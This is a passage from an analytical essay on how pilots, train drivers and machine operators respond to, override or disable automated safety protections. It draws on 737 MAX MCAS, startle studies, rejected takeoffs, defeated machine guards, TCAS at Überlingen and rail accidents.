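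The ten-second figure comes from tests Boeing ran in a turn that the pilot steadily tightened, a harsher condition than a normal climb. Lion Air 610 stayed controllable for about ten minutes, so the figure isn't a measure of how long a MAX crew had to survive. Two pilots are also too few to show how often crews would respond slowly. But one slow response from a professional test pilot was enough for Boeing to know that it couldn't count on crews to respond quickly.

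The standard figures for pilot response time also had little evidence to support them. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports the Indonesian finding that Boeing wrongly assumed pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. The House report gives four seconds, probably because it includes one for recognizing the problem. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on these times.

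Three flights is a small sample, but the loss of two is hard to reconcile with a near-perfect success rate. If 99% of crews could handle the failure, the chance of losing at least two of three flights would be about 1 in 3,400. This calculation is only a rough check, because the flights were not a random sample and two of them involved the same aircraft. A success rate of 50% or even 75% would fit the record much better.

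### The dispute over the crews

Ethiopian investigators said that MCAS had made flight 302 unrecoverable. US investigators agreed that MCAS was a cause of the crash, but argued that proper use of the existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane", as Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports. Ethiopia's final report left out these comments, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

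France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, made a similar criticism. In a statement quoted by Flightradar24, it said that the crew's "inadequate actions" and poor coordination had contributed to the accident, particularly before MCAS first activated. During that time the stick shaker was active and the airspeed readings disagreed, but the pilots did not carry out the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Following it would have meant reducing thrust, and the hand wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed.

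The strongest US and French criticism is that the pilots did not reduce thrust. Doing so did not require them to know about MCAS, and it would have given them more time and less force to work against. The first Lion Air crew had also shown that the failure was survivable, although with a smaller sensor error and an extra pilot.

Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed on the Hudson, told Congress that the startle factor "is real and it is huge". Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, objected that the instructions pilots received after the first crash listed many possible signs but didn't name MCAS, explain how it used the sensors, or require training on it. Aviation Week reported that regulators around the world had ordered airlines to distribute the instructions without any formal training.

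The FAA had deleted mention of MCAS from a draft of its directive because it thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. The Ethiopian flight gives some support to both the FAA and Endsley. The crew reached the cutout switches within about 35 seconds without a full explanation of MCAS, but they then needed to understand it well enough to use electric trim safely. Boeing's bulletin did warn that nose-down trim could resume five seconds after a pilot released the thumb switches, but reading that warning is poor preparation for applying it in a dive.

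The NTSB's criticism of the crew is consistent with its earlier criticism of Boeing. A well-trained crew could probably have saved flight 302, but a manufacturer that relies on pilots to contain a failure has to show that ordinary crews will do so reliably. Boeing hadn't shown this, and blaming the pilots would not have made later crews more reliable.

### Rewriting the condition

The FAA changed the procedure nine days after the first accident, and again when the MAX returned to service.

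| Version | When to use the checklist | Main guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accidents | Uncommanded stabilizer movement "occurs continuously" | Use the cutout switches, then trim by hand |
| November 2018 | Uncommanded movement occurs together with any of nine listed signs | Leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight |
| November 2020 | Uncommanded movement is continuous or does not suit the flight conditions | Keep the autopilot and automatic thrust off; slow down or use both pilots if the wheel is hard to turn |

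The 2018 wording removed the main ambiguity by including repeated movement, so a crew no longer had to decide whether trim that stopped every few seconds was continuous. The listed signs included a stick shaker on one side, rising nose-down force, and disagreeing airspeeds or altitudes. But one of the most useful signs, an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, worked on fewer than 20% of MAX aircraft because of a software error. Boeing had known about the error since 2017.

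The order of the steps also mattered. A crew that trimmed the aircraft level electrically before using the cutout switches would have little force left to hold, but a crew that used the switches first might be unable to trim the aircraft by hand. The directive mentioned in a note that pilots could use electric trim first, but did not require it. The Ethiopian crew's situation met the entry condition and they took the listed action, but the aircraft was still out of trim.

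The 2020 wording is broader and depends more on judgment, since pilots must decide whether a stabilizer movement suits the flight conditions. Applying the checklist by mistake does little harm if the aircraft is close to level trim, because the crew loses electric trim but can still use the trim wheel. Missing a real runaway can lead to the loss of the aircraft. A broad condition is therefore easier to justify here than for the Airbus procedure, which disabled stall protection.

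The FAA also required pilots to train for the MAX in a full flight simulator. The FAA and regulators from Canada, Brazil and Europe had airline pilots of varied experience try the new checklists before the FAA approved them. That evaluation led to changes in a related checklist for unreliable airspeed.

The more important change made the checklist less necessary. The FAA decided that safe flight must not depend on how quickly a crew performs a procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. The new MCAS compares the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS and the rest of the speed trim system until the end of the flight, and a light alerts the crew. On the three flights, the sensors disagreed by about 20 and 59 degrees, far above this limit.

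When two sensors disagree, comparing them does not show which one is right. The MAX therefore has to shut off MCAS when one sensor fails, whereas a reactor with three channels can rely on the two that agree. Losing MCAS is acceptable because the aircraft can fly and land safely without it, as the FAA found in analysis, simulation and flight tests.

If both sensors failed in the same way, as the frozen probes on the A321 did, the comparison wouldn't detect the fault. Boeing therefore also limited what a false activation can do. MCAS may now act only once each time the measured angle rises too high, and it must stop while the pilot can still control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone. A crew that doesn't recognize the fault should still be able to fly the aircraft, even with a false stick shaker.

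## Recognising and following a rule under stress

The redesigned MCAS requires less of pilots than the original did, but the first seconds of an emergency still matter under every view of who should decide. An operator with final authority has to judge whether the protection is right. A crew with a written rule has to notice that its entry condition holds and then remember what to do. People who leave a protection on need restraint, because they may think it is about to kill them. Even a machine that detects its own faults may switch itself off and hand over control without warning. Most of the experiments on how well people handle these tasks used airline pilots in simulators.

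### Expected and unexpected emergencies

In 2013 Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published a test of how 18 working Boeing 747 pilots responded to a stall, wind shear near the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots first faced these emergencies in the form they practice in training, and all 18 responded correctly. When they faced the same emergencies in unfamiliar forms, they frequently struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They were also slower to respond to the unexpected versions, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*.

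The pilots Casner's team studied knew the procedures, so their difficulty was probably in recognizing when to use them. But the team did not report checking how surprised the pilots were, which makes it hard to separate the effects of surprise from those of unfamiliarity.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, gave 20 pilots the same stall twice, once with warning and once without. The pilots had just practiced the FAA's recovery procedure. In both stalls, a simulated tailwind cut their airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator quietly trimmed the nose up. In the announced version, the pilots knew the stall would come at a landmark. In the surprise version, they believed they were in a different experiment, about spatial illusions, and the researchers had them look away to rate their motion sickness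 just as the stall began. Half the pilots got the surprise version first.

| Step in the procedure | Pilots who met it, expected stall | Pilots who met it, surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect automatic thrust early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push enough to avoid prolonged or repeated stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use nose-down trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

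When the pilots were surprised, their average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though part of the delay came from looking away. No pilot met more of the criteria when surprised. Pilots who failed to push first had not necessarily pulled up, since making large roll inputs at the same moment also counted as a failure. Although surprise disrupted the order of their steps, all the pilots recovered, and they lost only 186 feet more altitude on average.

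In 2009, the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 pulled back on the controls during an unexpected stall near Buffalo, New York, overriding the stick pusher. The plane crashed, and fifty people died. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* cites the crash as an example of misjudgment under surprise.

Reports from real flights show a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar emergencies. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) describes a NASA review of 107 incident reports. Twenty-two concerned "textbook" emergencies, which usually involve one failure, a good checklist and plenty of simulator practice. Crews handled 19 of these well, but only 6 of the other 85.

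The 86% and 7% figures are not success rates for airline crews, because pilots file these reports voluntarily, usually after something has gone wrong. "Not handled well" also covers bad checklists and mistakes by people outside the cockpit.

### What stress does to attention and memory

Under stress, attention narrows to whatever seems most prominent or threatening. Working memory, which people use to hold and combine information for a few seconds, also shrinks. Well-learned movements are affected much less, according to Burian and colleagues. A frightened pilot may therefore fly accurately but not notice that two instruments disagree.

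This is a problem for entry conditions with several parts. The A340 crew, for example, noticed the rising strip but did not connect it with the captain's pull.

A first diagnosis can make matters worse because people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and discount the rest (confirmation bias). They may also continue a familiar series of actions after it has stopped working. NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, warns in the summary of a study that startled pilots can discard a well-learned procedure and do "the first thing that comes to mind".

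Alarms take up some of the little attention that operators have left. In 1996, a blocked pitot tube caused the captain's display on Birgenair Flight 301, a Boeing 757, to show a false airspeed. The autopilot raised the nose by 18 degrees and the automatic thrust control cut power. The crew then received contradictory overspeed and stall warnings. They agreed that the backup airspeed display was correct but never flew by it, and the aircraft crashed off the Dominican Republic. The MAX crews similarly faced a stick shaker and conflicting airspeeds before MCAS first moved the trim.

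Researchers distinguish surprise, a mismatch between events and expectations, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden and intense. In the stall experiment, the pilots' average surprise rating rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10 and their startle rating from 1.2 to 4.3, but their anxiety did not rise significantly. This suggests that a wrong expectation may be enough to disrupt a procedure, even without much fear. One pilot described having a different "mental image" of the task and needing to switch.

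A newer experiment points more toward startle than surprise. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 pilots flew eight scenarios in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft while listening to numbers through their headsets and clicking a button once for odd and twice for even. Each extra point on a five-point startle scale was associated with a 49-millisecond delay in these answers. Surprise had no separate significant effect, and neither reaction significantly changed accuracy.

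The two experiments measured different things. Clicking for odd and even numbers measures a pilot's spare mental capacity, but it doesn't require working out what has gone wrong. A wrong expectation could ruin a diagnosis while barely slowing the clicks. The difference between the lowest and highest startle ratings corresponds to only about 0.2 seconds, much less than the delay in the stall experiment. But the pilots knew they were safe, and a real emergency would probably startle them more.

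In one of the eight scenarios, a simulated bird strike damaged the angle-of-attack sensor and set off a false stall alarm and stick shaker that didn't stop. The pilots didn't need to respond, yet the false activation appeared to disrupt the number task about as much as failures that made them struggle with the controls. The effect of a lightning strike, by contrast, faded quickly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the continuing noise may explain the difference. If so, a false warning can take up the attention a crew needs to recognize that it is false.

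### Steps learned by heart

Some emergencies require action before pilots can consult a checklist, so they learn certain steps, called memory items, by heart (EASA, 2013). The runaway stabilizer procedure is an example.

In *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, Au (2005) tested 16 Boeing 737 pilots on five such procedures at a US airline's crew base. The pilots sat in front of a poster of the cockpit and talked through what they would do. They believed the research was about the alerting system, so they had no reason to revise the procedures beforehand. One pilot guessed the real purpose and was excluded, leaving 15 in the analysis.

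The pilots made 23 errors in choosing a checklist, 20 of which Au attributes to fixation on a single cue. In a scenario with a surging engine, pilots who focused on the banging noises chose the checklist for fire or severe damage, while those who focused on the exhaust temperature chose one for overheating. Only one pilot went straight to the correct checklist. Another found it after the experimenter used the word "surging".

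Pilots also added steps of their own. Four would have tried the electric trim against a runaway stabilizer before using the cutout switches, and one of them would also have engaged the other autopilot. Trying the trim was understandable, because one pilot had stopped a real runaway with the trim switches. But on the 737 MAX, using those switches would have allowed MCAS to issue another command.

The test involved no danger, so stress can't explain these errors. Au expects pilots to do worse in a real emergency. But they would have a second pilot and real instruments instead of a poster and a description, so we can't use the test to estimate how often crews would err in flight.

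A United Airlines study that Au cites compared crews making an emergency descent from memory with crews reading the checklist. The crews reading the checklist took longer over the steps but reached a safe altitude sooner, because the crews working from memory sometimes forgot the speedbrakes. By 2005, several airlines and some manufacturers were reducing the number of memory items, but researchers had not established which of the remaining items pilots must know by heart and which they can safely read.

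### Bainbridge's irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation may expand these problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations. The operator therefore gets the hardest part of the job and loses the routine work that used to provide practice.

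Operators need practice to maintain their manual control skills and their ability to diagnose a system, which people learn by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need a sense of what the system is doing now. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects has no time to do this, nor does a driver who suddenly has to take over from an automated car.

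At worst, crews have to supervise a function they don't know exists. In 1991, ice damaged both engines of an MD-81 after takeoff from Stockholm, and they began to surge. An automatic system increased their power without the pilots' knowledge, which worsened the surging and contributed to the failure of both engines. Neither the pilots nor the airline knew the system existed.

Rare faults in a protection are an extreme case of Bainbridge's argument. At Airbus's rate of one false activation in roughly 150 million flights, a pilot who makes 15,000 flights in a career has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of experiencing one.

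The automation can still be worthwhile. If it prevents 90% of emergencies but doubles the chance that a crew mishandles each remaining one, crews still mishandle 80% fewer emergencies overall. But the higher chance of mishandling means that operators of a reliable system may need more training, even though its reliability makes that training look unnecessary.

Training can have the same ironic effect. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea to the standard remedies of human factors, including training and procedures, which can worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Airbus's double-blockage exercise may have done this by having pilots rehearse a response to a failure that no airline had reported.

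### The rejected takeoff

Every airline takeoff includes a rule for making a decision under stress. Before the aircraft moves, the crew calculates a decision speed called V1. The aircraft can stop in the available distance at speeds up to V1, and from V1 onward it can safely continue the takeoff after an engine failure. The pilot who is not flying, or an automatic voice, calls out V1 as the aircraft passes it.

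The list of reasons to stop gets shorter as the aircraft accelerates. van Es (2010), in *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*, describes a typical policy:

- Below about 80 or 100 knots, the pilot stops for any failure or warning.
- From there to V1, the pilot stops only for an engine failure or a problem that affects safe handling.
- After V1, the pilot continues unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly.

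Most modern aircraft also suppress many warnings during takeoff, from about 80 knots until 1,500 feet above the ground. This keeps minor faults from distracting the crew when distraction is most dangerous.

The crew needs a default because the aircraft uses up runway while the pilot hesitates. Suppose an aircraft passes V1 at 140 knots, or 72 meters per second, while accelerating at 2 meters per second squared. If the pilot waits another 2.1 seconds, the extra delay that surprise caused in the stall experiment, the aircraft covers about 155 meters and gains 8 knots. Braking at 3 meters per second squared from the higher speed takes about another 105 meters. The aircraft needs about 260 meters more runway to stop, even if the pilot's decision is otherwise perfect.

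Pilots reject about one takeoff in 1,800, and almost 90% of rejections happen below 100 knots. A long-haul pilot might reject one takeoff in 25 years. Rejections after V1 are rarer still, but Van Es found 135 accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which the pilot rejected the takeoff after V1. In 90% of them, the aircraft could not stop on the runway.

With hindsight, van Es judged that pilots should have continued the takeoff in 51% of the cases from 1980 to 1993 and 44% of those from 1994 to 2008. By that judgment, stopping was justified in at most 49% and 56% of cases respectively, since some of the remaining cases were unclear. The accident rate fell by about 25% after the industry issued a training package in 1993, but better engines, tires and warning systems may explain some or all of the improvement.

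In one of the mistaken cases, a Boeing 747 was taking off from Frankfurt in 1993 when the crew heard a bang and the aircraft swung left. The captain, who had just seen two buzzards above the runway, believed both left engines were damaged and rejected the takeoff at 177 knots, above V1. The captain then had to steer onto soft ground to avoid equipment beyond the runway. Only one engine had taken in a bird. The aircraft could have flown with one engine damaged, but the failure of two is among the accepted reasons to stop.

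Most rejections after V1 (77% in the earlier period and 82% in the later one) were for reasons other than engine problems. Van Es argues that engine failures are easier to judge because crews have instruments and a predefined rule, whereas nothing defines "unsafe to fly" for a vibration or a burst tire. This explanation is plausible, but engine and tire problems were the most common reasons for the mistaken rejections, so a clear rule evidently does not prevent a crew from misjudging what has happened.

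Pilots can also reject a takeoff because of vague sensations. Flight Safety Foundation describes a Boeing 737 first officer who closed the throttles 12 knots above V1 after odd speed indications and strong sideways movements. A page hosted by EASA describes an experienced first officer who rejected a takeoff above V1 and afterward could not identify any reason.

The exception for an aircraft that can't fly is still necessary. OPSGROUP cites a 2017 MD-83 accident at Ypsilanti, Michigan, as a case where rejecting the takeoff above V1 was right. The pilot pulled back to lift off, but the nose didn't rise because wind had jammed part of the tail while the aircraft was parked. The aircraft overran the runway, and everyone aboard survived. The pilot didn't need to know the cause to see that the nose wouldn't rise, so that outcome was a usable condition for rejecting the takeoff.

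Van Es's sample includes only rejections that ended badly, not late rejections that ended safely or takeoffs that crews correctly continued, so the 44% isn't the chance that a pilot makes the wrong choice after V1. The figures above imply that 10 million takeoffs include about 5,600 rejections, about 600 of them above 100 knots, and fewer than 2.5 accidents or serious incidents following a rejection after V1. Serious violations of the rule are rare, although the sample can't show how much of that is due to the rule.

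Evidence from rejected takeoffs also applies only partly to overriding protections. Before the takeoff roll begins, the crew has already chosen a default action and expects to make a decision within the next minute, whereas a protection may activate falsely after hours of quiet cruise. Overriding a protection also has no equivalent of V1, the calculated speed at which the safer choice changes from stopping to continuing. Rejected takeoffs are therefore good evidence for deciding in advance, but weak evidence that pilots will recognize an unexpected fault in a protection.

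### What makes a rule usable

A rule for the first seconds should have few conditions. If a crew checks each condition correctly 90% of the time, and the checks are independent, it will get all of them right 73% of the time with three conditions but only 53% with six. However, removing a condition may make the rule apply to harmless events that the condition excluded. The conditions that remain need to be easy to check and still exclude many harmless events.

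Ideally, one observable cue would be enough to show that the rule applies. But people under stress fixate on a prominent cue, so that cue has to be one that rarely appears without the fault. The pressurizer level at Three Mile Island and the Airbus strip were both easy to read, but they misled crews. If no single cue is reliable enough, a computer can combine several and show the result, as reactor control rooms do with the margin to boiling.

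A rule should include a default action for when the crew can't decide in time. Under the takeoff rule, they continue the takeoff, and under the reactor rule, they keep injecting water. The right default for a protection depends on which error does more harm.

Practice should vary how the emergency appears. In a simulator at Delft in the Netherlands, ten airline pilots practiced engine and rudder failures in a changing, unpredictable order, while ten others practiced them in predictable blocks. All then faced an unfamiliar combination of the same failures. Nine of the ten who had practiced unpredictably landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten. The groups were small, and because the test came soon after the practice, it is unclear how long the benefit would last. But the difference was large, and both groups had spent about the same time flying.

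### The case for trained judgment

Fixed rules can't cover every emergency, however well they are worded. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that advanced aircraft have too many possible states for "if-then" checklists to cover. As automation handles the familiar emergencies, those left to the crew will be rarer and more unusual. Hancock and colleagues therefore want training that builds adaptable judgment.

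Experienced crews can show such judgment. In 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 as it leveled off at 24,000 feet. By their own estimate, the crew completed all or much of 17 checklists in 13 minutes, largely from memory, and landed. One of them recalled having time to consult the emergency checklists only twice. No rule written in advance could have covered how to combine those procedures. In Au's test, two pilots who had opened the wrong checklist realized from its irrelevant steps that it didn't fit, and found the right one. More experienced pilots also slowed less in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, although experience may not have been the cause.

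The main reply is that crews need judgment most when they are surprised, which is when the 747 pilots and the pilots in the stall experiment performed worst. Judgment also improves through feedback, and pilots can't get regular feedback on a fault that most of them never meet. Some of Au's pilots trusted their knowledge of the engines enough to let them overheat during a restart, which could have turned a temporary loss of power into engine damage.

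That reply is strongest for faults that engineers can foresee and that leave only seconds to act, and weaker for emergencies that no procedure describes or that leave the crew time to investigate. A fixed first action can give the crew that time, as long as it is safe under every likely diagnosis. Varied practice helps with both kinds of emergency, because a crew needs judgment even to recognise that a simple rule applies.

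## Why operators disable protections without good cause

Surprise and fear explain many errors in an emergency, but operators also switch off working protections during normal work, when they have plenty of time to think. They do it because a protection slows their work, because it keeps activating when nothing is wrong, or because they wrongly believe it is faulty, as some of the six Airbus crews did. Sometimes a protection really has failed, and operators keep running the machine without it. Famous accidents can't show how common these practices are, so surveys and routine monitoring are better evidence.

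### Defeated guards in German factories

Many machine tools have a guard door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. A worker can run the machine with the door open by bridging the switch, removing it, or leaving a spare key in it.

Germany's accident insurers collected 940 questionnaires on how often protective devices are defeated in metalworking, about two-thirds of them from inspectors and company safety specialists. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports that respondents estimated, on average, that nearly 37% of devices were defeated. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this into 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. These figures are estimates by people who know the factories, not counts. The company safety specialists, who may know their own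 machines best or may want to defend them, gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

Production pressure (saving time, pressure to perform and higher output) made up 43% of the reasons respondents gave for workers defeating guards.

Inspectors also examined 202 machines with defeated guards in detail. Most weren't old (58% dated from 1995 or later). Among the machines whose guards workers had defeated for automatic running or setup, 30 to 40% had no safe way to do the job with the guard working. For example, a worker who has to watch a tool cut metal to adjust it can't see through a closed, opaque door. But when workers had defeated a guard for a particular task, they left it defeated more than two-thirds of the time after the machine went back to automatic running, although restoring it was usually quick.

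The operators also saw less danger than the inspectors did. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), the operators rated the added hazard at 2.5 on average and the inspectors rated it at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues assume the inspectors' rating is close to the truth. The 27 accidents and 13 near misses on these machines give that assumption some support, although the defeated guard did not cause all of them.

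The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with 839 respondents. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that guards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. This isn't directly comparable with the first survey's 37%, which was a share of devices in metalworking rather than of machines in all industries. In wood and metalworking, the later figure was 39.6% of machines. If each machine had three guards and workers defeated each guard independently 15% of the time, about 39% of machines would have at least one defeated guard. The 39.6% could therefore reflect a large improvement or none. More than half the respondents thought the practice had declined over the previous decade.

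In the later survey, respondents most often named troubleshooting (63%) as a time when operators disable protections, followed by setup (52%) and repair (51%). In all three, a person needs to be close to a machine that the guard is designed to keep people away from.

Workers often defeat guards with a manager's knowledge. Half the respondents said that a superior had been aware of a defeated guard. Where managers tolerated the practice, workers had defeated guards on 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere, and accidents from defeated guards were about twice as common. Tolerance may not have caused all of this difference, because small companies both tolerated the practice more and had less money for better machines.

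### Überlingen and the collision-avoidance rule

Airliners carry a protection against mid-air collisions called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether any will come too close. It first warns of the traffic and, if the danger continues, issues a command such as "climb" or "descend", which the pilot normally flies by hand. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other to descend.

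Late on July 1, 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two screens, noticed late. The final seconds went as follows:

- 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly.
- 36 seconds before, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
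- 29 seconds before, the controller repeated the instruction to the Tupolev.
- 8 seconds before, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster.

A Boeing and a Tupolev collided near Überlingen after both descended. The Boeing's crew was following TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system, while the Tupolev's crew was following the controller. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

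It matters for judging the crew whether the controller's instruction to descend or the TCAS command to climb came first. The cockpit recording shows the crew already discussing the controller's instruction when TCAS contradicted it, although AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) puts the TCAS command first. To follow TCAS, they would have had to reverse a maneuver they had begun and disobey a controller who then repeated the instruction and who they assumed could see the whole situation. The controller couldn't see the TCAS commands and didn't know that the Boeing was descending too.

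The rules were unclear about what the crew should do. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that investigators found the international rules ambiguous, which had led regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently. A near-collision between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001 had also served as a warning. One crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of a TCAS command to climb, and the violent last-second maneuver injured about 100 people.

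The rules now explicitly require crews to follow a TCAS command immediately, even if it contradicts the controller, and never to maneuver in the opposite direction. Crews tell the controller as soon as they can, and the controller stops giving that aircraft instructions until the crew reports that the conflict is over. According to OPSGROUP, a crew may decline a command if something worse threatens the aircraft, such as terrain or a stall. *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organization, also lists an exception for aircraft that can't perform the maneuver, such as when they are already near their maximum altitude.

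The international rule makes no exception for crews that can see the other aircraft, although US practice lets a crew decline a command if they have definitely identified the traffic and can stay clear of it. The argument for the US practice is that a pilot looking at the other aircraft has evidence that TCAS lacks. But the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and can't see what the other crew has been told to do. EUROCONTROL describes a crew that ignored a command on approach because they misinterpreted what they saw.

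The rule comes close to the second view in this dispute, that the protection should stay in charge. That view is easier to defend for TCAS than for stall protection, because a false TCAS command usually takes the aircraft only a few hundred feet off its altitude, while a crew that acts independently can thwart both crews' attempts to avoid a collision.

Engineers also changed the TCAS software. The 2002 version could fail to reverse its commands when two aircraft were both climbing or both descending and stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. The newer version detects that one crew isn't complying and reverses the other crew's command, provided at least ten seconds have passed since the first command and at least four remain.

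### How often pilots follow the command

Estimates of how often pilots fail to follow TCAS commands run from 1% to 62%, depending mostly on the method.

| Method | Commands not followed correctly |
|---|---|
| Keyword searches of incident databases | 1% in Europe, 4% worldwide |
| Survey of pilots (2017) | About 11% |
| European radar data, original method | 62% |
| The same radar data, revised method | 45% |
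| Simulator experiment (2013) | 32% of runs |

*What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) used radar data from a year of flights over the busiest part of Europe, more than nine million flight hours. Commands were rare, about one in every 6,600 hours. The study compared each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after a command with the speed the command required. Aircraft met the standard after only 38% of commands, and 34% of aircraft appeared to be going the wrong way.

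That second figure was mostly an artifact of the method. Two-thirds of the commands were to level off, typically when the aircraft was climbing or descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute. The pilot reacts within the five seconds the standard allows, then slows the climb by the expected 480 or so feet per minute each second. After eight seconds the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, so the original method recorded this correct response as "opposite".

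*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) added a method that allows for reaction time and acceleration. By that measure, 55% of pilots followed the command, 31% moved the right way but too weakly, 9% made no marked response, 4% responded too strongly, and 1% moved the wrong way. About 10% therefore made no marked response or moved the wrong way, close to the 11% that pilots' own accounts suggest.

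Pilots complied much less often with the commands that demanded the most of them. They followed 29% of commands to climb and 34% of commands to descend, compared with 62 to 69% of commands to level off. Of 38 aircraft flying level when told to climb or descend, only two were following the command after eight seconds, and 24 had made no marked response. The sample is small, and radar timing can be off by several seconds. But the difference makes sense, because a pilot in level flight has to leave an assigned altitude on a machine's command, while a pilot told to level off was often about to do so anyway.

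*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports that pilots in the simulator experiment complied fully in 68% of runs but were in compliance for 96.6% of the time that commands lasted. A brief lapse at the start therefore makes a run count as a failure, whether or not it is dangerous.

Radar can't show why a pilot didn't follow a TCAS command, so EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots. About 3,800 from 90 countries responded, and 131 gave a reason for not complying. The most common reason, at 45%, was that they had seen the other aircraft. Another 15% said the command ended before they could respond, and 11% were too close to the ground. Fewer than 5% said they didn't trust the system, and fewer than 4% cited a contradictory instruction from a controller. EUROCONTROL judged that about 38% of the reasons might be legitimate. In most of the other cases, pilots trusted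 their own eyes over TCAS, and they misdiagnosed the situation if the aircraft they saw wasn't the one TCAS was tracking.

These pilots overrode or ignored TCAS but left it on. The radar data also show how often crews disabled it. Over 14 days, 0.6% of airline flights spent at least five minutes at higher altitudes in a mode that warns of traffic but gives no commands. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. The display still shows nearby aircraft in that mode, so nothing obvious is missing. Crews can therefore disable a protection without meaning to, and a survey of motives would miss these cases.

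On another 1.4% of flights, TCAS was out of service, switched off or not installed. European airlines are usually allowed to fly with a broken unit for up to ten days, or three in German airspace. Fourteen aircraft reported no working TCAS on all 14 days. Some may never have had the equipment, but the figure suggests that a time limit works only if somebody checks that operators follow it.

### Two trains without a working warning system

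On September 19, 1997, a high-speed train from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died. Britain's Automatic Warning System sounds a horn in the cab when a train approaches a signal at caution or danger, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't acknowledge it. The system was off on this train, and the driver missed two caution signals and saw the red one too late to stop.

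The protection on the Southall train was already faulty when a colleague of the driver isolated it so that the train could run. The rules of the time didn't require the railway to withdraw the train at once. The train also carried a newer system, on trial, that could have stopped it automatically, but nobody had switched it on. Isolating the faulty equipment was reasonable. The error was to keep running at up to 125 miles per hour with passengers aboard and nothing in its place, and that was a failure of the company and its rules more than of the driver.

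The crew of a steam-hauled charter train had no good reason to override the automatic brakes at Wootton Bassett, in Wiltshire, on March 7, 2015. The driver didn't acknowledge a warning for a temporary speed restriction in time, so the brakes came on, as designed. The crew should have let the train stop and then spoken to the signaller. Instead, according to Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, they canceled the braking after the train had slowed by only about 8 miles per hour. Their method also left the equipment unable to brake the train again. The train then passed a red signal and stopped across a junction that a high-speed train had cleared less than a minute earlier. Nobody was hurt.

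The Wootton Bassett crew may have meant to override only one unwanted brake application, but they disabled the protection for every signal ahead. If operators have no easy way to override a single action, they will use whatever stops it, which may be the switch that turns off the whole protection.

### Chernobyl and the revised list of violations

The explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, is the best-known case of operators disabling protections, and the usual account is partly wrong. The crew was running a test at very low power and had switched off emergency cooling and blocked several automatic shutdown signals. The first international review, published that year by a group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, relied on Soviet information and presented these acts as serious violations that caused the accident.

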